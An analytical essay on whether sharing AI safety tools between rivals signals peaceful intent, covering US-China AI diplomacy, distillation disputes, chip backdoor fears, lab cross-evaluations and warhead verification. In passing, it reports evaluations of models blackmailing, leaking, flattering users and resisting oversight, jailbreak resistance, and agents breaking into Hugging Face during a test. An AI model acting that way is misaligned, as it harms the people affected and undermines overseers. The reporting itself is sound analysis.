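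More recent results suggest a looser connection between capability and safety. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) studied up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025. Scores on two knowledge tests correlated at 0.60 with success at practical tasks, but at −0.44 with avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios and only 0.08 with resisting jailbreaks. When they added newer models, for about 40 in total, the two safety correlations changed to −0.16 and 0.34, respectively, though chance could explain both changes.

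They also found that similarly capable models from different companies differed in safety, so the developer's choices probably matter. But a single score can be misleading. On one test they examined, a model that labeled every example unsafe would have outscored five of the 21 real models.

Other studies mostly support the view that capability and safety are separate. *PropensityBench* (2025) found a correlation of only about 0.10 between a model's general quality and its reluctance to use dangerous abilities. *XL-SafetyBench* (2026) tested ten leading models in ten languages and found that attacks succeeded less often where a model did better on a general language test. The correlation was −0.47, but it almost disappeared after adjusting for differences between models and between languages. *LPS-Bench* (2026), however, found that AI agents that operate computers were generally safer if they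 were better at following instructions, especially if they used proprietary models. It suggests that this was partly because the companies that made those models had done more safety training.

These correlations don't show what would happen if a developer shared a safety method. More capable models might score well on a test of ethics even if research on ethics contributed nothing to their capability. A low or negative correlation doesn't make a tool safe to share either. Tests of weapons knowledge don't reward general capability, but their questions may be among the most dangerous things to give a rival. A better experiment would be to train the same model with and without a safety method and compare its general abilities. Bai and colleagues did something close to this for RLHF, and similar results for other methods would be useful.

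### Is most of this already public?

One reply to these worries is that a rival can already read much of this research. Anthropic put its helpfulness data online, and Alibaba's researchers could use published interpretability methods to design their model. If a tool is freely available, sending it to a rival adds almost nothing to what the rival can do. RAND considers a related argument, that China's skilled researchers will eventually discover most of what American researchers know.

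RAND accepts part of this argument, but replies that a lead of even a few months could be important, especially if AI progress speeds up. How much sharing helps the rival therefore depends on how long it would have taken to get the same thing without help. Sharing an unpublished method that a rival would take eight months to find saves it eight months, while sharing a published one saves it no time.

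The reply is convincing for published methods and general testing software, but weaker for unpublished training techniques, classified weapons knowledge, and the practical skill that engineers pass on in person. Companies also choose what to publish, so the safety research they release may be less sensitive than the research they hold back.

### What each tool would reveal about intent

Sharing a public tool is safer than sharing a private one, but it is weaker evidence of peaceful intent, because even an aggressive developer loses nothing by sending a rival something the rival could already download.

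Sharing more valuable technology could reveal more about a developer's intent. Suppose a developer is 12 months ahead of its rival and has an unpublished training method that, if shared, would cut the lead to four months. A developer that hoped to use its lead to dominate the rival would be very reluctant to share the method. A peaceful one would lose less, so sharing it might be evidence of peaceful intent. But the peaceful developer would be giving up eight months of its lead without being sure that the rival is peaceful too.

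So sharing a tool reveals little about intent if an aggressor would lose nothing by sharing it, but the tools that an aggressor would lose something by sharing may be unsafe for anyone to share. The table below compares the tools. The ratings of usefulness and misuse are rough judgments that draw on work by RAND and by Bucknall and colleagues. The last column is an inference from the theory of costly signals, not a measurement of how rivals have reacted.

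| Tool | Usefulness to a rival | Risk of misuse | Likely signaling value (inference) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published training methods | Low, since the rival can already use them | Little added by sharing | Very low |
| Unpublished training methods | High | High, since they may improve capabilities | Moderate, if sharing gives up a real lead |
| Interpretability findings | Hard to predict | Moderate | Low if published, perhaps moderate if not |
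| General testing software | Moderate | Low | Very low |
| Questions about weapons or cyberattacks | High | High | Moderate, if they reveal methods the sender might have used |
| Robustness and monitoring tools | High, including for the military | Moderate to high | Low to moderate, since an aggressor may not want its rival's weapons to work better |
| Shared protocols | Moderate | Low | Low |
| Research on verification methods | Moderate | Low to moderate | Low, unless the sender lets others check its own models |

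Verification may avoid this problem, because it lets a developer reveal something about its plans without giving its rival a more capable model. But an aggressive developer could spend years on joint research into verification methods and then refuse to let anyone inspect its data centers. Agreeing to inspections would be harder for it if they could expose something it needed to hide, such as a large training run it had promised not to carry out.

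## What have AI rivals shared so far, and how was it received?

By early December 2026, the United States and China had agreed to warn each other about serious AI incidents, and the US government expected the two countries to compare methods of testing models too. Neither government had publicly reported sending a warning or sharing a test. American AI companies, whose rivalry is commercial rather than military, have shared considerably more with each other.

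### From the 2024 talks to Shenzhen

American and Chinese officials held their first government talks on AI on May 14, 2024. Both sides called the talks constructive, but the meeting produced no joint statement or project, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. The Americans complained about misuse of AI, including by China, and the Chinese complained about American limits on chip exports. Diplomats responsible for North America led the Chinese side, while officials from the National Security Council and the State Department led the American side. Geopolitechs infers that Beijing mostly wanted to steady relations, while Washington wanted a specialized channel for managing risks.

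That November, President Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. This is probably still the clearest commitment the two countries have made about AI, but it was little evidence of peaceful intent. They set up no way to check it, and a government planning a nuclear attack might also want humans to make the decision.

Formal talks on AI risks then stopped for two years, according to the aisafetychina newsletter's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. They restarted after President Donald Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. On May 19, China's foreign ministry said that he and Xi had agreed to a dialogue between their governments (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026). The White House had not formally announced one by then. Trump told Fox News that it was hard to agree on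 guardrails "when we are competing with each other." Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was more definite, saying the two countries would set up a protocol to keep powerful models away from non-state actors, such as terrorists. Almost any government would want that, whether or not its intentions toward its rival were peaceful.

In September, Bessent met China's vice premier, He Lifeng, in New York and proposed that each country notify the other of AI incidents that could threaten national security. China's commerce ministry then said the two countries had held their first dialogue on AI, according to Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*. The ministry was apparently not counting the 2024 talks. Trump and Xi met in Washington that week. Before the meeting, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China did too. Xi told him that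 the two countries should use their strengths in AI instead of guarding against each other, according to Guangming Online's *Xi says China, U.S. have more reasons to cooperate than compete* (2026).

Two days later, the governments announced a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents. In *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, Berkowitz (2026) quotes the American text, which uses the Trump administration's name for AI. The Chinese text was one page long and gave few details, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

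On November 10, Bessent told an audience in New York that he also expected the two sides "to exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models" before release. He said the leaders' next meeting, in Shenzhen, would advance the dialogue, but that neither side should have illusions about their differences, according to Business Standard's *US, China must stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation, rivalry* (2026).

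Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19. The next day, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Xinhua reported more vaguely that Xi had urged the two countries to "ensure that AI remains under human control," which could refer to weapons or to chatbots, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Trump also announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails," but did not say what they would contain, when they would be ready or how they would apply, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

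| Subject | American account | Chinese account | Publicly known result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular dialogue | Talks on the "risks and benefits" of super intelligence, with the next meeting by November | Talks on the risks and benefits of AI, with another exchange in November | A first round in September. No published outcome from a November round. |
| Incident channel | Either government swiftly tells the other about a serious incident involving its models | A communication mechanism for AI-related incidents | An agreement to create it, but no public rules for using it |
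| Testing methods | Bessent expects an exchange | Not in the public summary of the September agreement | No reported exchange |
| Military AI | Humans always involved, and no autonomous AI in major military actions | AI to remain under human control | No public explanation of how it would work |
| Joint guardrails | Trump says he and Xi agreed to create some | Xi calls for joint work to prevent AI security risks | No published text |

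The November exchange is the hardest to confirm. As of November 17, the day before the Shenzhen summit opened, the governments had not announced a separate date for the exchange, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Officials may have discussed AI at the summit without saying so. But on November 28, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that neither side had explained how even the military understanding would work.

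The incident channel is the most concrete promise, but its value depends on details the governments haven't published. Suppose an American AI agent breaks into a Chinese power company's network during a test. American officials would have to decide whether this counts as a serious incident and whom to call. Chinese officials would have to decide whether to believe it was an accident, since an attacker could say the same thing. EconoTimes cites Christopher LaRoche, who argues that without shared criteria one side may mistake a technical failure for an attack.

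The two countries also have a poor record of communicating in crises. The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* reports that in 1999 American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts after American planes bombed China's embassy in Belgrade. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told the newspaper that a notification system doesn't require the two sides to trust each other first, only to recognize that both are vulnerable. That makes the system easier to agree on, but agreeing to it therefore reveals little about either side's intentions.

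### Is safety talk a way to hold China back?

Several Chinese experts welcome talks on AI risks but suspect that the United States wants to use safety to preserve its lead. According to aisafetychina, Cai Cuihong of Fudan University would accept exchanges of incident reports and testing methods but says China would not accept "being folded passively" into frameworks that the United States alone defines. She also warns against using AI security as an excuse to restrict open models, scientific exchange and the movement of researchers. After Shenzhen, the economist Cui Fan said that Washington appeared to want to manage risks jointly while keeping its technological advantage, according to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026).

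Pakistan, a founding member of an AI cooperation organization that China launched in July 2026, shares China's suspicion. At the UN Security Council that September, Pakistan's representative warned that safety measures "must not become instruments of denial of technology." Roytburg interprets this as a reference to American chip controls, or to rules that would favor a few top models over open ones.

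Some American statements support the suspicion. Brookings quotes Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, who wants safety agreements that would probably put "some constraints on China's development of AI" and "modest constraints" on American capabilities. Brookings rejects this approach for treating a dialogue about risks as an arms control negotiation. In an essay that September, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for a safety slowdown and also said that a Chinese lead in AI would gravely endanger the world. An American can sincerely fear AI accidents and also want to stay ahead of China, and a Chinese reader can't tell from a proposal for safety limits which motive matters more, because someone who cared only about the lead might propose the same limits.

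In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, Xiao Qian (2026), a colleague of Sun's at Tsinghua, finds contradictions on both sides. She says Washington wants to discuss shared risks while treating China's progress in AI as a threat and expanding sanctions and export controls. But she says Beijing has not publicly set out what it wants from the dialogue, so the United States has largely shaped the agenda. That makes it easier for Chinese critics to see the dialogue as an American project.

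### Is testing access a chance to copy?

American suspicion centers on distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a more advanced one. In a memo around the time of the Beijing summit, Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal American AI (Axios, *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit*, 2026). In June, Anthropic accused the Chinese company Alibaba of what it called the largest known distillation attack on its models (Uren, *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*, 2026). On September 8, three American agencies accused six Chinese companies of "malicious campaigns," probably with their government's awareness. China called the accusation groundless.

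Anthropic says it caught the Chinese company MiniMax while MiniMax was still copying Anthropic's models. According to Anthropic, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release. Anthropic attributed the copying to MiniMax based on technical traces and on its timing, which matched MiniMax's public plans.

These accusations of copying also affect what Americans are willing to share. A Chinese tester with access to an American model would collect its answers, and could train another model on them. The risk depends on what the tester asks. Long answers to difficult programming problems could be very useful to a company that wants a better programming model, but refusals to help with a bomb would be of little use. An American official who already believes that Chinese companies copy models with their government's knowledge might reasonably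 hesitate to allow even the less risky tests.

A Chinese model has helped protect an American company. In July 2026, during a test, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, later told the Security Council that safeguards in closed American models had blocked his team from using them for defense, so the team fought the attack with an open Chinese model. Xiao identifies the model's maker as Z.ai and presents the case as evidence for cooperation. But American officials were considering extra security reviews of Chinese models.

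The model helped because Z.ai had already released it to everyone, so the episode doesn't reveal how Z.ai or the Chinese government feels about the United States.

### Nvidia and the suspected backdoor

Pakistani officials feared that American nuclear locks contained a "kill switch," and China has since raised a similar concern about American AI chips. On July 31, 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia to explain possible backdoors in the H20, a chip the company sold in China. The regulator noted that American lawmakers wanted exported chips to have location tracking. It also said that, according to American AI experts, Nvidia's chips had "mature tracking and location and remote shutdown technologies," as translated in *China Asks Nvidia to Explain Possible Security Risks of Exported H20 Chips* (Export Compliance Daily, 2025). Nvidia replied that its chips had no backdoors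 that would let anyone control them remotely (Fortune, 2025).

The regulator was probably referring in part to the Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton had introduced that May. China's state broadcaster, CGTN (2025), made the same connection. The bill aimed to stop smugglers from taking restricted chips to China. Vendors at a market in Shenzhen openly sold these chips, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. That July, the White House also proposed exploring location checks.

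In one kind of check, a trusted server at a known place sends a signal to the chip, which replies with proof of its identity. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so if a reply arrives after 10 milliseconds, the chip can be at most 1,000 kilometers away. A server in Kuala Lumpur could therefore confirm that a chip had not gone to Shenzhen, which is about 2,500 kilometers away. A smuggler could make the chip seem farther away by delaying the reply, but couldn't make it seem closer.

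This check reveals only roughly where a chip is and can't turn it off. An American official would see it as protection against theft. Engineers at a Chinese data center would see a chip that responds to a server in a country openly trying to limit China's computing power, and they would have to trust that the connection could not do anything else. It is hard to distinguish a connection that only checks location from one that can also disable chips, and that ability might become visible only in a crisis, when the chips stopped working.

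The summons doesn't prove that Chinese officials believed there was a backdoor. Doubts about American chips also help Chinese chipmakers, and the regulator cited unnamed American experts instead of publishing evidence from the chip. The concern about future chips was more reasonable than the claim about the H20, since the proposals for location checks were public.

In March 2026, a House committee voted 42 to 0 for a milder version of the Chip Security Act, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026). That version required companies to check for and report smuggling, but not to install location tracking or remote shutdown. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reported that congressional leaders agreed in early December to attach the act to the annual defense bill, which had not yet passed. Senator Elizabeth Warren said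 the aim was that any chip leaving the country "should be tagged so we can tell what country it goes to." A Chinese regulator would probably take more notice of that remark than of the mild wording in March.

A better-documented example came in July 2026, when China's National Vulnerability Database warned that versions of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, released between April and June could send users' locations and identifiers to remote servers without consent, according to Huang's *China Says It Has Found Security Vulnerabilities in Anthropic’s Claude Code*. Alibaba banned its employees from using the tool. An Anthropic engineer confirmed that the company had launched an experiment in March to stop unauthorized resellers and "protect against distillation," and said it was removing the code, according to CBS News' *China warns of "security backdoor" in Anthropic AI coding tool*.

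Anthropic does not offer Claude in China, so it had not shared this tool with the people who complained about it. But the case shows how each side's fear can confirm the other's. Anthropic added hidden monitoring because it suspected Chinese companies of copying, and its discovery gave those companies good reason to suspect hidden features in other American software. An American safety tool would now face that suspicion, even if Washington offered it for peaceful reasons.

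### What have competing companies shared?

In early summer 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI ran their in-house tests on each other's models. Each company gave the other access through its developer interface and relaxed some safeguards that would have interfered with the tests. Each published its results on August 27 under the title *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic–OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*.

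Anthropic tested four OpenAI models for behavior such as flattering users, helping with misuse and resisting oversight. It found that o3 and o4-mini, which reason at length before answering, behaved as well as its own models or better, while GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to help simulated users do harm. OpenAI found that Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 were good at following a developer's instructions over a user's conflicting ones but weaker than o3 and o4-mini at resisting jailbreaks. On questions designed to provoke false answers, the Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of the time, while the OpenAI models answered more often and made more mistakes.

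Anthropic's praise for o3 is fairly good evidence that it reported its results honestly, because a company trying to market its own models would prefer to find its competitor's worse. The praise is weaker evidence of how Anthropic would treat OpenAI in general. Both companies tested models that were already public, and by the time they published, OpenAI had released GPT-5. Neither had to expose an unreleased model or admit a problem its customers could not have found themselves.

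The companies evidently trusted each other to run an honest safety test, but their behavior outside the exercise suggests that this trust did not extend to their products. Weeks before the results came out, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude, saying that OpenAI's staff had broken its terms of service (Wired, *Anthropic Revokes OpenAI's Access to Claude*, 2025). Anthropic said it would still allow access for safety tests and benchmarking. OpenAI's co-founder Wojciech Zaremba told TechCrunch that the dispute was unrelated to the joint exercise and that he expected competition to stay fierce.

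Companies have also released safety tools publicly. In 2024, Google DeepMind published Gemma Scope, which helps researchers examine the internal workings of its open Gemma models. In 2025, Anthropic released software for tracing how a model arrives at an answer. It then released Petri, a program in which one AI model holds many test conversations with another, and a third scores them for bad behavior. When Anthropic used Petri to compare 14 models, its own Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out slightly ahead of GPT-5. Anthropic published the code, so a competitor that suspects marketing can rerun the test. Such releases may well make AI safer, but a company that wanted only good publicity or more influence over testing standards might publish them too.

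The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, handles more sensitive information. In March 2025, it announced that all its members, which by then included Amazon and Meta, had agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. Such sharing could reveal more than a public release, since a company that reports a flaw in its own model gives competitors something they could exploit. But the exchanges are confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether members report embarrassing failures or only threats they all face.

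Rivals have given little public sign that they regard any of this as evidence of good intent. They have been more open about distrusting proposals for common rules. In September 2026, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic asked the Security Council for shared rules. Delangue told the same meeting that a few companies and countries controlling AI was a bigger risk than powerful AI. Roytburg adds that only a few rich companies could easily meet the testing requirements that OpenAI and Anthropic favor. Both sincere and self-interested companies could support such requirements, so competitors have some reason to be skeptical.

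### A warning without the method

On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced in their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* that each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the US government first. They withheld their methods and the names of the algorithms, but said that the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer American standards designed to withstand quantum computers.

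The warning is useful even without the method, because anyone can respond by moving to the newer standards. It is also believable, since both companies moved up their own switch to the first half of 2027, which they would hardly do for an invented problem. Britain's cybersecurity agency, which the US government had briefed, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026).

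It is less clear what a Chinese official should infer about American intentions. A public warning gives up a chance to spy, just as telling a rival about a flaw in its software does. But American networks need the same protection, and the warning may have been the only way to get thousands of organizations to act. The official would also notice that the US government had heard first and might know the method, while China had been told only that a problem existed. Without the names of the algorithms, China can't tell which of its systems are most exposed.

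Withholding the method was still sensible, since publishing it would have helped attackers before defenders could respond. But withholding it makes the statement more useful as a safety measure than as a signal of peaceful intent.

### When cooperation leads to a lawsuit

Antitrust law limits cooperation among competitors because agreements to hold back products can hurt customers. On September 18, 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. The Associated Press reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026) that the plaintiffs treated public support for slowing AI development by the companies' leaders as an illegal agreement.

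The suit's claims are unproven, and they concern slowing development, not exchanging test results. A company that tells a competitor about a flaw isn't agreeing to delay its own products. But if one company warns another that a type of model is dangerous and both then delay their releases, a plaintiff could describe the warning as the start of a deal.

Companies disagree about how much antitrust law hinders cooperation on safety. Amodei had asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while OpenAI's Sam Altman said safety work need not wait for one. In the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), most of the experts who answered opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

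Legal risk also makes a refusal to share harder to interpret. Suppose peaceful companies would otherwise refuse 10% of the time and aggressive ones 20%. If a competitor initially thinks a company is equally likely to be either, a refusal lowers its estimate of the chance that the company is peaceful from 50% to 33%. If fear of lawsuits leads a further 20% of each kind to refuse, the refusal rates rise to 30% and 40%, and the estimate falls only to 43%. A company that simply wants to keep its advantage can cite legal risk, and its competitors will find it difficult to prove otherwise.

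## What would make a shared tool more convincing?

A shared tool can fail to reassure a rival because it might contain a backdoor, someone could use it for something else, an aggressor would have shared it too, or the sender might later change its mind. Each problem needs its own solution. Engineers have made the most progress on backdoors, mostly while working out how to inspect nuclear warheads.

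### Fear of a backdoor

Suppose a country has promised to dismantle warheads, and foreign inspectors want to confirm that a sealed container holds plutonium from one of them. They could check with a radiation detector, but its readings would also reveal secrets about the warhead's design. The two sides can solve this with an information barrier, a set of hardware, software and procedures that hides the detector's readings and shows inspectors only simple answers such as yes or no.

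The host must know that the device leaks nothing, and the inspectors must know that it reports truthfully. MacArthur, Hauck and Thron (2012), of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, explain in *Simultaneous Authentication and Certification of Arms-Control Measurement Systems* that satisfying either side alone is fairly easy, but satisfying both is hard because each wants to be the last to examine the device in private. A host that goes last could rig the device to show a green light every time, and inspectors who go last could hide a transmitter in it.

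The United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) designed a barrier together under the Trilateral Initiative, which ran from 1996 to 2002. Langner, Hsue and colleagues (2001), in *Attribute Verification Systems with Information Barriers for Classified Forms of Plutonium*, describe how it works:

1. An operator puts the sealed container in the detector and starts the measurement with a simple switch. The device accepts no other instructions.
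2. The detector counts neutrons and gamma rays, and a computer uses them to calculate how much plutonium there is and of which kinds.
3. The computer checks whether plutonium is present, whether there is less than a tenth as much plutonium-240 as plutonium-239 (as in weapons), and whether the mass is above an agreed threshold.
4. The device shows yes or no for each question. The measurements stay in memory that loses its contents when the power goes off.
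5. If anyone breaks in during a secret measurement, a separate security circuit cuts the power.

The device also has an open mode, in which inspectors can measure plutonium that isn't secret and see all the data. The measuring equipment receives no signal indicating which mode is in use, so inspectors have some reason to expect it to work the same way on a real warhead.

To deal with rigging, MacArthur and his co-authors propose that the two sides design the device together and ban any part that either side doesn't fully understand. The host then checks several identical copies. The inspectors choose one at random for the inspection and at least one more to take apart at home. Both sides test the inspection copy on site before using it.

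Choosing copies at random makes cheating risky. Suppose the host prepares ten copies, and the inspectors randomly pick one to use and two to take home, where they would spot any tampering. The host has the best odds of cheating undetected if it rigs three copies, which gives a 17.5% chance that the inspectors use a rigged copy and take home two good ones. But there is also a 53% chance that they take home at least one rigged copy and catch the host. Both sides also have to guard the copies the whole time, and MacArthur and colleagues admit that the practicalities are "not well understood."

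The same methods could help with shared AI tools. A receiver can read a program's source code and build its own copy. Chips are harder to check, because a factory could add something that isn't in the published design. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists checking a finished chip against its design as a problem that still needs research.

### What the warhead tests found

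Russian engineers built the barrier that the Trilateral Initiative had specified and demonstrated it in the closed city of Sarov in June 2009. Kondratov, Livke and colleagues report in *AVNG System Demonstration* that the device gave the correct result for every container. It also shut down properly when the testers opened a door during a secret measurement or cut the power.

The American observers had to stay in a conference room outside the secure area and watch the measurements on video each afternoon. To check that the video was genuine, they gave the Russians unpredictable objects, such as an airline baggage tag, and looked for them on screen. They also phoned in requests to wave at the camera and chose one of the plutonium samples themselves. These precautions were clever, but the demonstration did not include an attempt by the host to rig the device, which would be a suspicious inspector's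 biggest worry.

Secrecy also made faults harder to find. Two earlier American prototypes had intermittent problems that appeared only in secure mode, when the engineers couldn't see diagnostic information. Langner and colleagues suggested showing error codes to the host alone, but an inspector would then have to trust the host's explanation of a failure.

The Trilateral Initiative ended seven years before the Sarov demonstration. New administrations in Washington and Moscow called it a success and left the next step to separate agreements with the IAEA, which were never negotiated. *Results and Lessons from the Trilateral Initiative* (2014), from the Vienna research center VCDNP, reports that Thomas Shea, who ran the IAEA's part of the project, considered authentication one of its unresolved issues.

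Britain and Norway started a similar project in 2007. They agreed on a design made from ordinary commercial parts, and each country built a prototype, according to Hoibraten (2011). Their device measured real plutonium in Scotland in 2012, and the engineers improved its accuracy before testing it again in 2014. The two governments still called it a research tool in *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015) and said that using it in a real inspection would be challenging.

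Inspectors have to trust the building where a device is used as well as the device itself. In a December 2010 exercise at a British nuclear weapons site, Norwegians played the inspectors and the British played the hosts. For security reasons, the hosts would not provide plans of the building or explain how the containers were made. The inspectors couldn't tell whether the hosts could fake a measurement, and they left without a workable inspection plan. A British and American exercise in 2010 and 2011 likewise showed that confidence "could be easily disrupted," according to FAS's *Human Factors in Verifying Warhead Dismantlement*.

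Norway and the United Kingdom distinguish confidence, a judgment based on evidence, from trust, a positive expectation about someone else's motives. Two states that barely trust each other can still be confident that they would notice cheating. An information barrier can therefore persuade a rival that a device is safe to use, but an aggressive sender could also supply a safe device.

### Weapons that can't strike first

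A tool with no backdoor may still have an offensive use. One proposed remedy is an "active shield", a weapon with built-in constraints, such as being able to fire only after its owner has been attacked. Patell and Guest take up this idea from the engineer Eric Drexler, who argued in 1987 that defense had traditionally required weapons that were also useful for attack.

Patell and Guest set three conditions for active shields. First, rivals must be confident that the weapons have the constraints and that the owner can't remove them and isn't building unconstrained replacements. Second, the shields must make up a large enough part of the arsenal, since an aggressor could otherwise attack with its other weapons. Third, the shields must be hard to deceive. The owner might fake an attack on itself to unlock its weapons, and a rival might hide a real attack to keep them locked.

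Each side would also have a reason to argue for rules it secretly knew how to get around. Simple limits are easier to agree on. A missile that disables itself in a particular country's airspace only needs to track its location, while a missile that activates only after an attack needs a way to determine what counts as one.

An interceptor that fires only at incoming missiles seems to meet Drexler's requirement, but it could still support a first strike by stopping the victim's retaliation. To be harmless, it would have to shut down if its owner had struck first. Patell and Guest discuss a similar idea, "automatic degradation," in which a first strike would lock or destroy some of the attacker's own important assets. But a false alarm could be disastrous, and few governments would accept a defense that might switch itself off by mistake.

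AI models are even harder to constrain. The United States could train its models to refuse to help dominate other countries, but nobody can yet make such refusals fully reliable. Anyone with a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, can cheaply retrain it to comply. A model trained not to design weapons might still do research that leads to them, or help build a successor without the same limits.

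### An aggressor that shares anyway

Sharing even a tool that nobody can misuse is weak evidence of peaceful intent if an aggressor would share it too. The evidence would be stronger if the sender also gave up something it would need for an attack. In the earlier radar example, a peaceful state gained 10 from being believed and an aggressive one gained 15. Suppose either state loses 2 by sharing a safety tool, so both would share it. If the sender must also withdraw tank divisions, and a peaceful state loses another 3 by doing so while an aggressive one loses another 18, only the peaceful state will accept.

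Withdrawing the tanks would separate the two types even without the tool. The tool might make the offer more useful to the rival or easier to defend at home, but the rival should judge intent by the withdrawal.

A sender that doesn't want to disarm could place assets in escrow instead. An independent third party would hold something valuable and return it only if the sender kept its promise not to attack. Patell and Guest note, among other difficulties, that if the third party returned the assets on a fixed date, an aggressor could wait until then and attack the next day. They suggest keeping AI chips in another country indefinitely while the sender goes on using them remotely. The host country could seize or destroy the chips if the sender attacked. But chips lose value as better ones appear, so the sender would have to keep adding new ones.

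An aggressor might also take its assets back by force. The third party could threaten to destroy them as soon as an attack began, so that the aggressor would have to strike two places at once.

The hardest question is how much to deposit, because a sum that would be painful to lose today may seem trivial to a state that has become much richer and more powerful. Suppose a country with a $30 trillion economy puts $600 billion in escrow, or 2% of a year's output. If AI then makes its economy ten times larger, the deposit is worth only 0.2% of a year's output, while the gains from dominating a rival may have grown. The deposit could rise with the economy, or consist of things that AI can't make more plentiful, such as prized historical artifacts. Patell and Guest present all this as speculative, and it seems very unlikely that any great power would agree to it today.

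Like other ways of tying hands, escrow is also better at restraining an aggressor than at revealing one.

### Intentions that change

A one-time gift can't reassure a rival about the sender's future governments, so a sender might instead share something that needs renewing, such as monthly updates to a testing tool. If the updates stop, the receiver has a warning that the sender's intentions may have changed. But a receiver that depends on the updates is vulnerable if they stop, so it should keep a working copy of the tool.

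Laws can also make a change of policy slower and more visible. Patell and Guest suggest requiring the president to consult Congress before using force against another country. The wording would matter a great deal, because an attack carried out by AI systems might not be covered. For example, a 2014 bill that Congress never passed covered combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week, and an AI attack might involve no members of the armed forces and be over sooner.

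Brundage also suggests that rivals share information tit for tat, revealing more as trust grows. In 1962 the American psychologist Charles Osgood proposed a way to begin such an exchange, which he called graduated reciprocation in tension reduction, or GRIT. One side announces a small concession and carries it out on schedule. It invites the other to respond, but the concession doesn't depend on a response. It keeps enough weapons to defend itself and continues for a while even if the rival does nothing in return. If the rival reciprocates, the next concession is larger. If the rival takes advantage, the first side responds firmly, but only enough to undo the gain.

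Critics object that a suspicious government can dismiss a small concession as propaganda or weakness. The Soviet halt to nuclear tests in 1985 supports this objection. Reagan thought it a small sacrifice, the United States kept testing, and the Soviet Union resumed in 1987. Gorbachev's later troop cuts, also unilateral, impressed the West much more. Osgood's method may therefore work only once the steps become large, when a peaceful state also has the most to lose if it has misjudged its rival.

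### Checking claims about models and chips

Developers and governments make many promises about AI that outsiders can't check. *Summary* (2026), by MIRI, an American research institute that works on AI risk, says that to verify an agreement, it helps to know where AI chips are, how people use them, and what the resulting models can do.

Baker and colleagues consider how to check rules on projects that use thousands of advanced chips for several months. A country would declare what it had done with its chips, and the other side would check that the declaration was true and complete. Trusted computers could repeat parts of a declared training run to see whether the results matched. Inspectors could look for undeclared work by estimating from power use how much work the chips had done. If they estimated 100 units and the declared projects accounted for only 85, the country would have to explain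 the other 15. Inspectors would also need to rule out hidden data centers.

They describe six methods, each of which might eventually be enough by itself:

| Method | What it could show | How mature is it? |
|---|---|---|
| Security features inside chips | Which models, data and code the chips used | Some features are common, but serious security problems remain, including suppliers that one side doesn't trust |
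| Devices that intercept data passing between chips | Whether the chips did only the declared work | Engineers could add some versions to existing chips, but the strongest need new hardware |
| Power meters and other sensors, plus repeated calculations | Whether the declared work is accurate and accounts for all the chips' activity | Engineers could add the sensors to existing data centers, but technical problems remain |
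| Whistleblower programs | Any violation that an insider knows about | Nearly ready, but accomplices may stay loyal |
| Interviews with staff | Inconsistencies in what staff say about a project | Fairly simple, but accomplices may lie well |
| Intelligence agencies | Any violation, including hidden data centers | In use for other agreements, but third parties can't easily check the findings |

Baker and colleagues think that a determined country could probably get around the first three until engineers make substantial progress on them.

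Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, estimate what states could verify now and after five years of serious effort. They think states could not yet verify compliance with rules about the work done in data centers, but could after that effort. Their proposal resembles an information barrier. Technicians would install simple verification devices in data centers, and a separate data center that both sides had checked would analyze the secret data without revealing it. But they expect verification of AI-enabled weapons to remain limited even after five years.

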